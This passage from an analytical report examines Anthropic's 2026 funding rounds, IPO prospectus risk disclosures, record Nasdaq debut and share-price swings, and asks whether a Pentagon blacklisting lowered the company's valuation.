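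Large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion, including $5 billion from Amazon, so that part was not a new decision to invest. The remaining $50 billion was still far more than Anthropic had raised in February.

The new valuation also put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, which had closed a round at $852 billion in March, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had taken over some of Anthropic's military work and was on much better terms with the Pentagon. Investors evidently did not consider the government's favor important enough to keep OpenAI's valuation higher, though the two valuations are about two months apart, a long time in this fast-moving market.

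By May, Lin's injunction had protected Anthropic from Hegseth's broader threat for eight weeks. The price investors paid that month therefore doesn't show what they would have paid if contractors still had to choose between Claude and the military. Lin gave the rising valuation little weight in August for this reason.

### The road to the prospectus

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 June. A confidential filing lets the SEC comment on a company's finances and risk warnings before competitors and the public can read them.

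The plan to list survived the export-control dispute later in June. By mid-July, bankers from Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase were sounding out investors and still aiming for an October listing, according to Quartz (2026). Companies had already raised $227.5 billion through listings that year, and investors were eager for AI shares. Such strong demand could have masked considerable worry about the federal government.

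Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) pointed out that the company's chief executive had argued in an essay weeks earlier for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. An investor worried that Anthropic would put its principles ahead of sales therefore had this essay to consider as well as the Pentagon blacklisting.

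### What the prospectus says about the government

Nolan reported that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages cover risks. The political warnings cover three events from 2026: Trump's order to federal agencies, the Pentagon's designation and the June export controls. Anthropic warned that it could lose revenue because of the first two, and that the government could again impose restrictions like the June ones.

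The company also warned that the government's attitude could damage its relationships with commercial customers and partners, Business Standard reported from a copy that Reuters saw before publication. Anthropic said the damage to its reputation could extend to employees and investors, whatever the final outcome of the government's actions. It warned about delayed and lost purchases, as its executives had when they described the problem to Lin in March, but did not include their dollar estimates.

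Anthropic also told investors that selling to agencies is risky because the government may change its view of the company or its technology. Nolan listed possible nationalization among the prospectus's political risks.

These warnings are weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thought the losses were. SEC rules require a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares risky, and a factor can be material because it would do great damage, even if it will probably never happen. The company doesn't have to say how likely each one is. If it leaves out an important risk and the share price later falls, buyers can sue, whereas an unnecessary warning does it almost no harm. Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though its list included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI.

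The political warnings are more informative than the usual warning that regulations may change, because they describe things the government had already done. They confirm that, eight months after the ban, Anthropic considered the dispute important enough to disclose to investors. They can't show whether it had cost the company $100 million or $2 billion.

### Shareholders' power to change Anthropic's position

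In March, Mathews thought that investors could influence the outcome by pressing Anthropic to compromise or hold firm. The company's structure after the listing gives new shareholders much less chance to do so. A single special share, owned by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders control, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose against shareholders' profits.

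Even if investors holding every ordinary voting share wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" and win back the Pentagon, they could not force the company to change its terms. They would have less than half the votes and could not replace most of the directors, though they could sell their shares.

An investor who expected Anthropic to refuse another government demand in a few years would therefore have to allow for that in the price. This cost is separate from the loss of customers in 2026 and could last even if Anthropic won every case over the current designation. The same structure could attract investors who think firm limits make Claude more trustworthy to businesses.

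### The Nasdaq debut

Buyers had no reason to think the dispute was over when the shares went on sale. The Section 4713 designation was still in force. In September, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) had described some disagreement within the administration about Anthropic.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, in the largest IPO on record. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that the offering consisted of about 980 million shares at $83 each:

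980 million × $83 ≈ $81.3 billion

Some reports gave higher totals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026) reported $93.5 billion. That is 15% more, the usual size of the option that lets banks sell extra shares when demand is strong. Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026) reported a larger total, which must include money from outside the basic offering.

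SpaceX held the previous IPO record, and Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its shares for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Most clients who manage their own accounts at the investment firm Vanguard did not buy shares, according to *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026).

The first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. That briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). These figures imply about 18 billion shares in total and a valuation of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. The shares closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

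Newly listed shares often rise on their first day, because banks tend to set the offer price somewhat low to be sure of selling everything. At the closing price, the sellers could have collected much more:

980 million × ($97.17 − $83) ≈ $13.9 billion

Worry about the government might have made the banks more cautious and widened this gap. But the banks were also selling more shares than anyone had ever sold in an IPO, during a bad week for technology stocks, and either would be reason enough to keep the price down.

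### The share price and the wider market

Anthropic went public just as investors were losing confidence in AI companies. On Anthropic's first day of trading, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (2026) reported that the index fell more than 3% the next day, losing all its gains for the year. Almazora reported that Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% that same day.

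To look for a political effect, an analyst would subtract the part of the fall that the market explains. The answer depends on how strongly Anthropic's shares usually react. If they normally move as much as the index, most of the fall needs another explanation:

8.5% − (1 × 3%) = 5.5%

If they normally move two and a half times as much, which is possible for a new AI stock, there is little left to explain:

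8.5% − (2.5 × 3%) = 1%

Analysts estimate this sensitivity from months of past prices, and Anthropic had been trading for only two days.

On 24 November the shares fell another 9%, to below $83, according to Moadel's *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (2026). CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, fell 8% the same day, and the Pentagon had not blacklisted either. The similar falls suggest that investors were selling AI companies in general, though bad news about Anthropic could also hurt companies that supply AI developers. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) described the stock as a widely used stand-in for the whole AI market.

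Moadel suggested that buyers were hesitating because a rival had backing from Nvidia and a prominent analyst had issued a warning. Three Wall Street firms were more optimistic, and one, Canaccord, thought the shares should reach $135.

The shares touched a low of $73.85 that week and then recovered quickly. They closed at $106.45 on 30 November after rising almost 16% in a day, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 3 December they hit a record of $123.18, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gave a closing price of $119.68, or 44% above the offer price. The German market report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's coming admission to the Nasdaq-100 index would raise the price further. Funds that track the index have to buy the shares whatever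 their managers think of the dispute.

The designation remained in force throughout. Between the low and the close on 30 November, Anthropic's market value changed by:

18 billion × ($106.45 − $73.85) ≈ $590 billion

A 5% political discount at the offer price would be about $75 billion, an eighth of that movement. A discount much larger than any sales loss Anthropic has forecast could therefore go unnoticed in the first two weeks of trading.

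The D.C. Circuit's decision on whether to rehear the case may be a better test. If the court announces it while the market is open, analysts can compare Anthropic's shares with other AI companies' shares over the next few minutes, before much other news arrives. If the court grants a rehearing and Anthropic's shares rise sharply, that would suggest investors thought the designation was costing the company money. If the shares barely move, investors might not care about the designation, or they might have already expected the decision.

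### Valuation compared with revenue

Anthropic's valuation grew partly because its sales grew. Dividing the valuation by run-rate revenue shows how much investors were paying for each dollar of annual sales. For November and December, the table multiplies the share price by the estimated 18 billion shares, then divides the result by the $81 billion run rate at the end of October.

| 2026 | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Ratio |
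|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February: funding round | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| 28 May: funding round | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| 19 November: offer price | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 18 |
| 19 November: first close | $1.7 trillion | $81 billion | 22 |
| Week of 23 November: lowest price | $1.3 trillion | $81 billion | 16 |
| 3 December | $2.2 trillion | $81 billion | 27 |

The ratio fell by about a third between February and the offer price. A fast-growing company's ratio usually falls as it gets bigger, because investors pay for the sales they expect in the future and very fast growth can't last. The fall may therefore not be a sign that investors valued Anthropic less because of its trouble with the government.

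Suppose a hypothetical company has $10 billion in annual sales. Investors expect sales of $50 billion next year and value the company at five times that amount, or $250 billion, which is 25 times its current sales. A year later, sales have reached $50 billion, but investors now expect them only to double, to $100 billion. At the same five times next year's sales, the company is worth $500 billion. The ratio of its value to current sales has fallen from 25 to 10, although it met every expectation and had no political problems.

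Investors had other reasons for caution. Anthropic's growth slowed over the summer, and it made an operating loss in the third quarter. Stan reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, much of it from a one-time charge. Some of the political pressure was also unrelated to the Pentagon. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Amodei in October to warn that the listing could make the financial system riskier, and her party will control both houses of Congress in 2027.

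By 3 December the ratio was back at its February level, but investors may still have been applying a political discount. Anthropic's run rate had probably risen since October, so the true ratio was somewhat lower. Investors may also have become more optimistic about AI in general, and might have paid more for Anthropic without the blacklisting.

OpenAI would be the best comparison for Anthropic, since it sells similar products and the Pentagon has not blacklisted it. But OpenAI doesn't plan to go public until 2027, so for now its valuation comes only from occasional funding rounds.
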